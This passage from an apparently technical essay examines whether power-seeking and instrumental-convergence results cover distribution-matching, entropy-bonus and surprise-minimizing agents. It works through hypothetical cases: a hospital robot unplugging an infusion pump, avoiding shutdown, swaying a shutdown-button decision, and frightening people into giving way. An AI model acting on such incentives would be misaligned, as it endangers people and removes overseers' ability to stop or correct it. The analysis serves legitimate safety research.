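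An agent that maximizes empowerment goes where it would have the most influence, but it doesn't have to use it. In the four-room grid, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that an agent with five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach many squares, and the food. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such an agent can get stuck on a toy, like a switch with many settings, because the toy is easy to control and responds at once. Seeking empowerment over a short horizon may therefore look nothing like seeking power over the world.

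With several agents, one agent's influence can reduce another's. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) had each agent maximize its own empowerment and treat the other agents' actions as interference. Two agents connected by a tendon formed a dominance hierarchy when their strengths were unequal and cooperated when their strengths were similar. Shah and colleagues also define an altruistic version, in which an agent maximizes another agent's empowerment instead of its own.

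Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, draw the most direct conclusion for AI safety. They study Self-AIXI, a learning version of AIXI, which is a theoretical agent that plans optimally over all computable environments. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, and their version includes a term measuring the divergence between its current policy and the optimal one. They show that this term also appears in a standard approximation to empowerment, and argue that an agent may therefore seek power as an end in itself as well as for later reward. Between two regions with equal short-term reward, it would prefer the one where it has more control.

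The derivation doesn't quite support this. The approximation equals the true empowerment minus the divergence, so it rises towards the true value as the agent learns and the divergence shrinks. This improves the estimate of the agent's influence without increasing the influence itself. The conclusion that the agent will move to places where it has more influence requires the further assumption that it also maximizes the empowerment term. The paper has no experiments that might test this. The divergence is also an average under the optimal policy, which makes it a forward KL, so the result wouldn't carry over directly to an agent that minimizes reverse KL.

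### Does high entropy favour safety?

Some of these experiments seem to support the claim in Millidge's *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022) that an entropy bonus steers agents away from low-entropy disasters such as a world full of paperclips. Occupancy agents spread out, while reward agents stayed near one food source, and one occupancy agent let its pet roam.

If the entropy term penalizes paperclips because they are uniform, it also penalizes stopping, because a robot switched off in storage is low in entropy too. Millidge's method of converting a reward into a target distribution has the same problem. It gives equal probability to outcomes with equal rewards, so if there are a thousand distinct ways to keep operating and one way to stop, all equally rewarded, operating gets a thousand times as much probability in total.

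The entropy term can even make an agent behave worse than a plain reward maximizer. Suppose the robot's battery is nearly flat. It can park, with a reward of 0, or unplug an infusion pump to recharge, with a reward of −5, and then make ten more two-way choices. A reward maximizer always parks. With an absolute entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, the 1,024 possible sequences of later choices give unplugging the pump a total weight of 1,024 × exp(−5), or 6.9, against 1 for parking, so the robot unplugs the pump 87% of the time. If the bonus is instead relative to a base policy that picks the two options equally often, the robot unplugs the pump 0.7% of the time. It would do so even less often with a base policy copied from a careful porter.

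Lowering the temperature helps, but only over a limited horizon. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot with absolute entropy practically never unplugs the pump to gain ten more choices. With a hundred choices ahead, the entropy is worth 6.93 units of reward, more than the penalty of 5, so the robot unplugs the pump almost every time.

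## Whether the power-seeking theorems cover distribution matchers

So far, the incentives to survive and to gain abilities have depended on a particular target or on the entropy term. Omohundro and Bostrom claimed more broadly that most goals give an agent such incentives, and several theorems now support parts of this claim for reward maximizers. The theorems work by counting the goals that favour staying on and those that favour shutting down. If the counting relies only on features that distribution matchers share with reward maximizers, the theorems cover distribution matchers too.

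### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the best-known version. Their agents move between a finite number of states, get a reward that depends on the state, and always follow an optimal policy. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power of a state = average over reward functions of [(1 − γ)/γ × (best achievable value from the state − reward for the state itself)]

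Here γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts the state's own reward because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

In the power-seeking paper's example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. Each room has two states. The agent can stay in either state of the right room, but in only one state of the left room. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, the left room has a power of about 0.58, because an agent that prefers the state where it can't stay can be there only every other step.

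These numbers depend on how one draws the rewards. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and swap its rewards between states in every possible way. Suppose the agent can reach one region only by taking action A and another only by taking action B, and the first region contains a relabelled copy of the second. Then at least as many of the swapped versions make A optimal as make B optimal. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, and a room where the agent can stay put contains a copy of it, so in this sense most reward functions favour staying on.

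### Pac-Man and retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the power-seeking results don't require an optimal agent. In their main example, Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and they form the orbit of the utility function. Death has the highest utility in two of the six, so a maximizer dies in those two cases and survives in the other four.

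The argument works because changing an agent's goal changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from death to survival if some fixed swap turns every goal that makes death more probable than survival into one that makes survival more probable. If n different swaps do this and never produce the same goal twice, then at least n times as many goals in each orbit favour survival as favour death. An agent that chooses death whatever its goal isn't retargetable. Maximizers, minimizers and satisficers are retargetable, and so are Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility.

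When Pac-Man can bring about any outcome with certainty, a Boltzmann-rational agent is a distribution matcher, with the exponentiated-reward target from before. The result therefore covers matchers in this setting, which is easy to check directly. Suppose the target gives death more than half the probability. The cherry then has less than half, so swapping its probability with death's makes survival more probable than death. Swapping death's probability with the apple's also does this, and gives a different target. In every orbit, therefore, at least twice as many targets favour survival as favour death.

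The table gives the probability of death for three agents. The Boltzmann figures use Turner and Tadepalli's utilities at a temperature of 1. The matcher's target is some ordering of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Death's rank in the goal | Maximizer | Boltzmann, utilities 10, 5, 0 | Matcher, target 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (2 of 6 orderings) | 100% | 99.3% | 70% |
| Middle (2 of 6) | 0% | 0.7% | 20% |
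| Lowest (2 of 6) | 0% | under 0.01% | 10% |
| Average over all six | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

For all three agents, death is more likely than survival in two of the six orderings. The probability of death averaged over the orderings is also the same for all three, as it would be for any rule that treats the outcomes alike apart from their place in the goal. But under any one ordering, a maximizer either always dies or never does, while a matcher dies with whatever probability the target assigns to death. A matcher whose target favours survival still dies on 10% or 20% of runs, and one whose target favours death survives on 30%.

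With a flatter target, such as 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, survival is more probable than death in all six orderings, because two of the three outcomes count as survival. The tendency also grows with the number of ways to survive. Turner and colleagues conjectured that an action leading to 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions, and Turner and Tadepalli proved it.

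### Imperfect control

Few agents can choose an outcome with certainty. Turner and Tadepalli have a general theorem for agents choosing between lotteries, but it covers only rules that depend on the lotteries' expected utilities. An agent that matches a distribution over outcomes doesn't follow such a rule. If its target gives death, cherry and apple a third each, every lottery has the same expected log-reward, −1.099. The matcher still prefers an even spread over the three, with a divergence of zero, to a certain cherry, with a divergence of 1.099. (In a single decision, an agent with only an action-entropy bonus does choose by expected reward, so the theorem covers it.)

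A lemma in the appendix has weaker conditions. If the outcomes are renamed in both the goal and the options, the agent must be at least as likely to choose the renamed option as it was to choose the original. A matcher meets this condition because KL divergence compares probabilities outcome by outcome, regardless of the outcomes' names. The agent must also be at least as likely to choose from a set of options as from any part of that set, which is true of all probabilities. Finally, the renaming must leave the agent with the same options overall, which depends on the environment.

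Suppose each of Pac-Man's actions has its intended result 80% of the time and each of the other two results 10% of the time. Renaming the outcomes then only reorders his actions, so the lemma applies. To match a target that puts probability 0.7 on death, he must aim for death on 86% of runs. If the target puts 0.2 on death, he aims for it on 14% of runs, and if it puts 0.1 on death, he never aims for it, because his other actions already lead to death 10% of the time.

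Real dangers are rarely so symmetrical, because it is usually easier to die by accident than to survive by accident. Suppose going left always kills Pac-Man, but going for the fruit also kills him half the time. The lemma no longer applies, because no action leads to a cherry as reliably as going left leads to death. If the target puts 0.7 on death, the matcher now goes left on only 40% of runs, and the remaining deaths come from failed attempts at the fruit. If the target puts 0.2 or 0.1 on death, the matcher never goes left. So under each of the six orderings, the matcher tries to survive on most runs but dies on at least half. A maximizer whose goal ranks death highest would still go left every time.

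### How a base policy changes the count

The counting argument assumes that the goal can favour any outcome as easily as any other. A base policy breaks this assumption. Suppose Pac-Man's base policy goes to the ghost, and so to death, 80% of the time and to each of two fruits 10% of the time, and the exponentials of his rewards are some ordering of 7, 2 and 1. Multiplying these by the base probabilities and rescaling gives death a target probability of 95%, 67% or 47%, depending on whether its reward is the highest, the middle or the lowest. Death is more likely than survival in four of the six orderings, which reverses the tendency towards survival.

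If the temperature is halved, the exponentials become 49, 4 and 1, the three probabilities become 99%, 39% and 13%, and death again outweighs survival in only two orderings. A base policy that accepts shutdown therefore protects against badly ordered rewards only while the rewards are small relative to the temperature. Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers is similarly limited, since they prove it only for a uniform base distribution.

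### Whether minimizing free energy is already power-seeking

Active inference seems to offer a way to avoid this counting. Its agents minimize expected free energy, the sum of ambiguity and the divergence from preferred states. The theory doesn't specify how far ahead they look. For an AI with no fixed lifespan, the total expected free energy may be infinite, but the agent can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. One might then say that minimizing expected free energy is the same thing as instrumental convergence.

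This argument is weaker than it looks. It assumes a long horizon, but the theory also allows an agent that looks only one step ahead. It also assumes the agent has free energy left to remove, but an agent that already matches its target and can observe everything has none. (An agent with poor sensors still has ambiguity to reduce, so the argument has some force there.) Most importantly, convergence is a claim about what different goals have in common. Animals keep warm and fed because evolution gave them preferences for a certain body temperature and enough food, so survival was already part of their target. By contrast, if Pac-Man's target gives death a probability of 0.7, minimizing free energy leads him to the ghost on 70% of runs.

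*Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* (2023) starts from control instead. By its definitions, an agent controls the variables it can fully predict, and everything else belongs to the environment. An agent gains power by leaving less of the future to the environment, which the post equates with minimizing the environment's free energy. Its example is a chess program that scores positions at random. The best of many random scores is usually higher than the best of a few, so searching deeper draws the program towards positions with many available moves, and it plays better. In a game against Bob, Alice reaches the limit of power when she can read his mind and foresee the whole game.

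The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues are about fully observable Markov decision processes, and their example is also deterministic. This conflicts with the premise that power-seeking doesn't arise in a fully observable process because nothing is uncertain. An agent that knows its reward function has no use for options it will never take, but for most reward functions its best plan still begins by avoiding shutdown. The person counting these reward functions is uncertain which one the agent has, but the agent doesn't need to be.

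The other premise, that prediction amounts to control, has simple counterexamples. A mind-reading chess player can foresee a forced checkmate and still lose. A prisoner may know what tomorrow will bring and be unable to change it, and a robot in storage has a very predictable future but little control over it. A commenter asked whether escaping death is the same as minimizing free energy, and was told that it is for goals that require future action. In that case, the incentive to survive comes from the goal, as it does for an ordinary reward maximizer.

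For a distribution matcher, reducing uncertainty can even be a step backwards, as it would be if the hospital robot went north every day.

### Goals drawn at random

The theorems are about most goals, but people worry about what a particular AI will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow treats an unknown AI's desires as a random sample and asks which of its choices we could predict. He assigns each possible world a desirability, with the same average for every world, a symmetrical spread around that average, and no correlation between worlds. He also lets each choice lead to its own set of worlds, so an agent can care about what it did as well as the outcome.

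In a one-off decision between two acts, an expected-utility maximizer with such desires is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, if the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act's value is an average over many worlds, so it tends to fall in the middle, while an act with a certain result is more often the best or the worst. Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later and, in many simple decisions, a bias towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

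A distribution matcher departs from these results because its objective rewards randomness. Suppose act A has one certain result, act B is a coin toss between two others, and the rewards come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the temperature. A maximizer prefers each act half the time. An agent that matches the exponentiated-reward target over outcomes gives B more than half of its probability in about 71% of cases, because the coin toss adds 0.693 nats of entropy. Gallow suggests that more may be left to chance if a novel and disruptive agent survives than if it doesn't. That would count slightly against survival for a maximizer but in favour of it for this matcher.

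Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a bias towards later choices is different from a bias towards staying alive. In each round, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play and face a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. A maximizer that settles on a complete plan in advance is likely to play, because most of the available plans begin with playing. An entropy bonus has the same effect. With no rewards, unlimited rounds and an action-entropy bonus, the agent plays in 78% of the rounds it reaches, because surviving gives it more decisions to make.

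### Power as a set of available lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney partly defends the power-seeking claim. He measures an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about from there. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a maximizer with a randomly chosen utility function is more likely to choose it. This favors survival, because a dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could usually bring about the same one by doing nothing.

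If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, every maximizer that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the larger set. A maximizer can always gain by moving a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so its best lottery lies on the edge of the set available to it. Tarsney answers the complaint that this definition of power makes the result trivial by pointing out that a maximizer will also accept some loss or risk to enlarge that set.

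Only part of this applies to a distribution matcher. The distribution it most prefers may lie well inside the set it can already reach, and then being able to reach more distributions doesn't help it. Suppose an agent can reach any distribution over three outcomes that gives each at least 10%, and someone offers it complete control over the distribution. A reward maximizer that prefers some outcomes to others always gains by accepting, but a matcher gains only if its target gives some outcome less than 10%. If we draw targets uniformly from all distributions over the three outcomes, 49% are already within reach. If the agent's minimum for each outcome is 1% instead, 94% are within reach.

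These percentages probably make real matchers look better than they are, because designers will usually want some outcomes to have a very low probability, and those are the targets that remain unattainable. Still, they show that many matchers can lack an incentive to seek power that nearly all maximizers share.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose one position lets an agent rule out any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely. A second position lets it raise any one outcome to 60%, with 20% for each of the others. A maximizer that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, while one that likes only one outcome prefers the second. Matchers that can randomize between their options also differ in which position they prefer, because a target of 49%, 49% and 2% is reachable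 only from the first position, and a target of 60%, 20% and 20% only from the second.

Tarsney concludes that the power-seeking claim is true but may predict little in a world where many agents limit each other's power and every gain in power requires giving something up. He thinks it predicts much more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In his view, even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be plenty to worry about.

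### What the count says about one chosen target

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorems don't support the conclusion people draw from them, because an agent that avoids shutdown need not want to disempower humanity, just as someone who finds money useful need not rob a bank. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad points out that they didn't prove this.

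He also shows how much the count depends on how the world is divided into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that entering Dreamland is equivalent to shutting down, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour in either version.

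For a distribution matcher, the answer depends on how the designer specifies the target. If there are four waking final states and one shutdown state, and the designer gives every final state the same probability, shutdown gets 20%. If shutdown is then divided into 1,000 dream states, the agent enters one of them 99.6% of the time. But if the designer assigns 20% to shutdown as a whole, dividing it into 1,000 states gives each one 0.02%, and the total stays at 20%.

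Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, and shuffled versions of that goal don't affect what it does. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the number of orderings that rank a crime first, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

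Turner and Tadepalli's work suggests the reply that a training process, as well as an agent, can be retargetable. They note that in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards for items outside it doesn't change where the agent goes. Algorithms that explore better can learn to fetch whichever item has the most reward. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. If they are right, a mistake in the reward will more often produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

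How much this matters depends on how likely mistakes are and what form they take. Suppose a designer intends a target with 0.7 on shutdown and 0.3 spread over 1,000 ways of staying on, and there is a 10% chance that training scrambles the target at random. The agent shuts down 70% of the time if the target is intact and about 0.1% of the time if it is scrambled, so the overall rate is 63%. The counting argument correctly describes the scrambled cases, but almost all of that 63% comes from the designer's choice of target.

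Mistakes are also unlikely to be random shuffles. The hospital managers' target gives 0.8 to north, 0.2 to south and 0 to shutdown. Only two of the six ways to arrange those numbers give shutdown 0, but managers who think about corridor traffic and forget about shutdown will always write one of those two.

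## Incentives to change the world to fit the target

A target over complete trajectories specifies how often the robot should take each action and how often doors should jam, lifts should arrive and people should step aside. The robot doesn't choose these last events, but if they happen more or less often than the target specifies, the divergence rises. This gives the robot an incentive to change how often they happen.

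### Policy and environment

The chain rule splits the divergence at each step into a part for the agent's actions and a part for the environment's responses:

KL(q || p*) = sum over steps of the average, under q, of [KL(policy || target's action rule) + KL(actual response || target's response)]

Kárný and Molnárová derive this by writing both distributions as products and taking the logarithm of their ratio, which gives a policy term and an environment term. The agent can reduce the policy term to zero by following the target's action rule. The environment term compares the actual probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action, with the target's. The agent can't change those probabilities, but it can influence which states and actions occur. The environment term therefore works like a fixed penalty on each state and action, and it favors those where the next state's probabilities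 are close to the target's.

Guillen Pegueroles and Russo (2019), in *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control*, write the optimal controller in a form that shows this penalty. In their example, the controller must steady a number that grows by 27% at each step and receives random noise with a variance of 0.6. The target for the next value is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 0.2. Averaged over 100,000 simulations, the number stays near zero.

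The noise alone has three times the target's variance, so the number still can't follow the target distribution, contrary to the paper's claim. Even with perfect centring, the mismatch is 0.45 nats per step, or 45 nats over the paper's 100 steps. The paper's controller can only push the number up or down, but one that could also replace the noisy part with a less noisy one would have a strong incentive to do so.

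### A biased coin

Suppose the hospital robot flips a coin to decide which of two wards to serve first. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the target specifies 50%. Each flip then adds

0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201 nats

The robot could replace the coin with a fair one, but the target gives that act a probability of one in a million. Replacing the coin with certainty would therefore add log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, once. This is worth it after about 690 flips. The best policy randomizes, with the odds of replacement equal to the target's odds times the exponential of the mismatch avoided:

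| Flips ahead | Mismatch with the old coin (nats) | Probability of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 500 | 10.1 | 2.3% |
| 690 | 13.9 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 99.8% |

The robot goes from almost never replacing the coin to almost always replacing it within a few hundred flips. A smaller bias delays the change but doesn't prevent it. With a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, replacing the coin becomes worthwhile after about 69,000 flips.

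An agent with the evidence objective would leave the coin alone. Heads and tails have the same log-reward, −0.693, so every coin has the same expected log-reward. The whole gain from making the coin fair comes from entropy, which rises from 0.673 to 0.693 nats per flip. The entropy term, which elsewhere limits how much an agent changes, is the only reason to change the coin here.

### People as part of the environment

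The same arithmetic applies when the environment's responses are people's choices. Suppose the robot meets people at a crossing, and the target specifies that they give way 90% of the time. They actually give way 70% of the time, which adds 0.154 nats to the divergence per meeting. The robot could frighten them once by driving straight at them, after which they would give way 90% of the time. If the target gives this act a probability of one in a million, the act adds about 13.8 nats. The improved match offsets this after about 90 meetings, which may take less than a week.

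If people gave way 99% of the time instead, the mismatch would be 0.071 nats, and the robot would have an incentive to make them *less* considerate, unlike a robot rewarded for a clear path.

This is a particular problem for targets based on records. The managers might take the 90% from last year's figures, intending only to describe a normal day. If the hospital then told staff to give priority to patients on trolleys, the robot would have an incentive to undo the change. (A decision to press the shutdown button is also a response of the environment, so a target that covers it gives the agent a reason to influence it.)

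### Targets over outcomes and over trajectories

The robot holds back for the first few hundred flips only because the target covers the act of replacing the coin. If the target covered only the results of the flips, the robot would replace the coin before a single flip, with certainty, to gain 0.02 nats. The chain rule shows what such a target leaves out:

KL over trajectories = KL over outcomes + average KL over the means used, given the outcome

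Targets over outcomes are common in active inference. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) defines the value of a policy as minus the KL divergence between its likely outcomes and the outcomes the agent wants. This value doesn't depend on how the agent brings the outcomes about, so a robot that wants a fair coin does equally well by buying one or stealing one. A target over whole trajectories can distinguish the two. If it gives buying a coin a probability of one in a thousand and stealing one a probability of one in a billion, a robot that matches this target buys a coin a million times as often as it steals one.

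These penalties can be outweighed, because the robot incurs the penalty for replacing the coin only once but gains on every later flip. To keep replacement less likely than not over a million flips, the target would have to give it a probability below about 10^−8745, and few designers would choose a number that small unless they meant zero. The penalty also depends on the total probability of all the ways to get the same result. If there are a thousand ways to replace the coin and the target gives each a probability of one in a million, the total is one in a thousand, and the gains exceed the penalty after about 340 flips.

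A designer can instead penalize the lasting result of the interference. Suppose the original coin has a seal, and the target specifies, independently for each flip, a 99.9% chance that the seal is intact. A broken seal then adds 6.9 nats to the divergence for every flip, far more than a fair coin removes. Replacing the coin therefore never lowers the total, unless the robot finds a way to forge the seal.

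### State-marginal matching

In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) trained agents to minimize the reverse KL divergence between the share of each episode they spend in each state and a target distribution over states. This objective doesn't penalize how an agent gets from one state to another, unless the designer includes that in the description of the state. The researchers wanted to improve exploration, since an agent that has learned to visit every state can quickly find a goal in any of them.

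The agent learns from the shadow reward, which depends on how often it visits each state. Lee and colleagues estimate these visit frequencies by averaging over all earlier versions of the policy. In a small gridworld, an agent without this averaging alternated between the left and right halves. Agents with other exploration bonuses spent too much time on one especially random square, while the distribution-matching agent spread its time evenly over the grid.

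Their larger experiments involved moving objects. In one, a simulated arm could move a block on a table. The target was uniform over the positions of the arm and block, except that it gave low probability to the block falling off, to large movements and to the arm being far from the block. It therefore penalized some ways of achieving even coverage. After a million training steps, the matcher covered the positions at least as evenly as the other methods, though Lee and colleagues admit that this comparison is somewhat unfair because their method maximizes evenness. When the agents then had to find unknown goals, the matcher's success rate was 20% higher than that of the next best method, and it needed only a quarter as many episodes to reach that method's level.

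In another experiment, a three-fingered robot hand was positioned above a handle, and the target was uniform over the handle's angles. Lee and colleagues trained the matching policy five times in simulation and tested each version on the real hand for 100 episodes. The policy turned the handle further in both directions than a standard method that rewards action entropy (p = 0.019 clockwise and 0.001 anticlockwise). In this very small-scale example, the environment term gave the matcher an incentive to move the handle because the target included the handle's angle, while the standard method rewarded varied finger movements.

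Lee and colleagues see an advantage in letting the designer choose a target that no policy can achieve. This freedom makes targets easier to write, but an agent with an unachievable target may never be satiated.

### Leaving parts of the environment free

A designer can remove the incentive to change the coin by leaving its factor in the target free, so that it always equals the coin's actual probabilities. The two then cancel for any coin, as they do for free action rules. If the target still gives the act of replacing the coin a probability of one in a million, the robot replaces it with that probability, regardless of how many flips remain.

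Guy and Kárný (2005), in *Stationary Fully Probabilistic Control Design*, do this for things the controller can't influence. They leave the starting state free. In a worked example they also leave the noise free, by giving the next state a target centred on zero but with the same variance as the actual noise. They note that this gives up control of the noise and generally saves effort. In Guillen Pegueroles and Russo's example, the same choice would raise the target variance from 0.2 to 0.6 and remove the 0.45 nats per step.

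If a quantity can change, writing its present value into the target gives the robot a reason to preserve that value. With a fixed target of 60% heads, the robot has no reason to replace the biased coin, but it has a reason to stop anyone else from swapping in a fair one, which would add 0.0204 nats to the KL divergence per flip. With a free factor, the robot has no reason to replace the coin or to stop others from replacing it.

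The drawback is that the agent has no goal for a free variable. If the managers want the two wards to have an equal chance, a robot with the coin left free won't help them, because it has no preference for a fair coin over one with two heads. Freeing the whole environment leaves only the policy term, so the agent copies the target's action rule regardless of the consequences. At the loading bay, where 90% of crossings end in a collision, a robot whose target rule is to cross half the time would collide on 45% of its trips.

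Freeing only people's reactions is less drastic, but it still leaves the robot some reason to influence them. Suppose the robot is late 5% of the time when people give way and 20% of the time when they don't, and the target specifies 5% in both cases. Even if the target doesn't specify whether people give way, the robot gains 0.028 nats per meeting by raising the rate at which they do from 70% to 90%. Frightening them then becomes worthwhile after about 490 meetings. To remove this incentive too, the designer would have to free the robot's punctuality, which is probably the reason for having the robot.

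In control as inference, the target doesn't constrain any of the environment's dynamics, and a separate reward expresses the goal. The robot can then prefer heads to tails, but not a fair coin to a biased one. With a reward of 1 for heads and a temperature of 1, replacing the coin that lands heads 60% of the time with a two-headed one gains 0.4 nats per flip. After 35 flips, that gain outweighs the penalty for an act with a prior probability of one in a million. In this example, the ordinary incentive to get more reward is about 20 times as strong as the earlier incentive to make the coin fair.

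### Agents that minimize surprise

An agent can also get its target from its own experience. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to keep their surroundings familiar. During each episode, the agent fits a probability model to the states it has visited so far, and its reward for a new state is the logarithm of that state's probability under the model. Improbable states are surprising, so the agent is minimizing surprise. This objective resembles the evidence objective, but its target keeps changing and it has no entropy bonus. It favours a narrow, predictable set of states.

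Berseth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that stands outside in changing weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but the inside is much more predictable than the weather. The robot therefore has a reason to change its surroundings even though nobody rewarded it for building.

The experiments used environments that become disorderly unless the agent acts. In the video game Tetris, where pieces pile up until the player clears complete rows, the surprise-minimizing agent played almost perfectly after 3,000 rounds of training. It never lost, matching the performance of an agent rewarded for not losing. Agents that sought novelty built ever more varied piles and got worse. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimizing agent learned to dodge fireballs and shoot the enemies throwing them. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while novelty-seeking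 agents jumped off. The game results are averages over six training runs, and the humanoid results are averages over twelve.

In another test, enemies chased the agent through a house with one safe room, whose doors changed position in every episode. The trained agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for much less later. It learned to do this only with an exploration bonus, because minimizing surprise alone didn't lead it to explore enough to find the room.

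A designer can also supply the target. Without changing the algorithm, Berseth and colleagues initialized the Tetris agent's model with pictures of a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged the pieces into similar patterns.

How much the agent interferes depends on its surroundings. To measure this, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states reached by surprise minimizers, novelty seekers and a random policy. In Tetris, the surprise minimizer's entropy was 11.9 below the random policy's, while the novelty seeker's was only 1.5 above it, so there was much more disorder to remove than to add. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the surprise minimizer's entropy was 2.9 below and the novelty seeker's was 17.2 above. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, because an agent in a stable environment can keep surprise low by doing very little. To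 address this problem, *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an agent that learns whether to minimize or maximize entropy, depending on which it can control better in its environment.

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang et al., 2021) extended surprise minimization to agents that see only part of their environment. The agents learned to find and control moving objects, because an object is unpredictable when its location is unknown or when it moves by itself. People are also unpredictable and move by themselves, so a capable surprise minimizer would have a reason to track them and restrict what they do, unless its designers left them out of its model of the world.

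### The dark-room problem

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that an organism that only wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The paper is written as an imaginary conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the organism expects. A dark room has low entropy in itself, but a creature that expects food, light and company finds it very surprising. Animals that live in caves have evolved to expect the dark.

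This reply explains why people leave dark rooms, but it doesn't explain why they would do more than one thing afterwards. Suppose someone's target gives 2% to lying in bed and 1% to each of 98 other activities. Lying in bed has a surprise of 3.9 nats and each other activity has 4.6, so a pure surprise minimizer would always stay in bed, while a distribution matcher would spend 2% of its time there. Schwartenbeck and colleagues have the agent match the distribution by minimizing KL divergence, so if it likes several outcomes equally, it tries to visit all of them equally often.

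Thornton, the information theorist, raises the deeper objection that the theory fits any behaviour and is true by definition if it allows any expectations at all. If it allows only expectations learned from raw sensory data, it predicts that agents will stay in the dark room. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, develop this into a dilemma. They argue that the claim that we leave dark rooms because we predict that we will is either false or true only in the empty sense that anything could be explained this way. They also point out that hunger in a dark room is quite predictable, and that an agent can remove a mismatch by changing its prediction instead of the world.

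In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that some predictions are harder to change than others. Predictions about basic bodily needs are firm from birth, while others strengthen through habit or social learning. This gives the theory more content, but most of the explanation then lies in where the predictions come from.

The dilemma is less serious for a designed agent, because the designer writes the target in advance and isn't using it to explain anything. But it does confirm that minimizing divergence doesn't by itself determine whether the agent stays in a dark room, explores or changes its surroundings. That depends on the target and on what the agent can do.

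### Finding a niche

Hafner and colleagues suggest that the target be a model that learns about the world. The agent then looks for a niche where its model can learn to predict events. They distinguish this from surprise minimization, which can settle on a trivial solution such as staying in a dark room. An agent that matches the target visits situations in proportion to how well its model can learn to predict them, so a more flexible model gives it a larger niche.

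The table shows the difference for 1,000 flips of the coin, with totals in nats. The model starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, then learns from the flips.

| Coin | Divergence from a fixed 50% target | Surprise under the learning model | Divergence from the learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% heads | 20.1 | 675.8 | 2.7 |
| Fair | 0 | 695.9 | 2.7 |
| Two-headed | 693.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

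The matcher with the fixed target does best by choosing the fair coin, and the surprise minimizer does best by choosing the two-headed one. The matcher with the learning model does almost equally well with a fair or a biased coin, because the model can learn either, and slightly worse with the two-headed coin. It would do best by picking a coin at random from a bag containing every possible bias.

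A flexible model therefore removes most of the robot's incentive to influence the coin, much as a free factor does, because the target adjusts to whatever happens. In both cases, the designer loses the robot's help in keeping the choice between wards fair. Hafner and colleagues hope that such models will make task rewards optional, but their paper is conceptual and has no experiments. An agent of this kind would still have a reason to interfere with anything its model couldn't learn to predict, and to look for new places that its model could learn to predict. With a broad enough model, its niche could be very large.

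## Outcomes the target makes improbable or impossible

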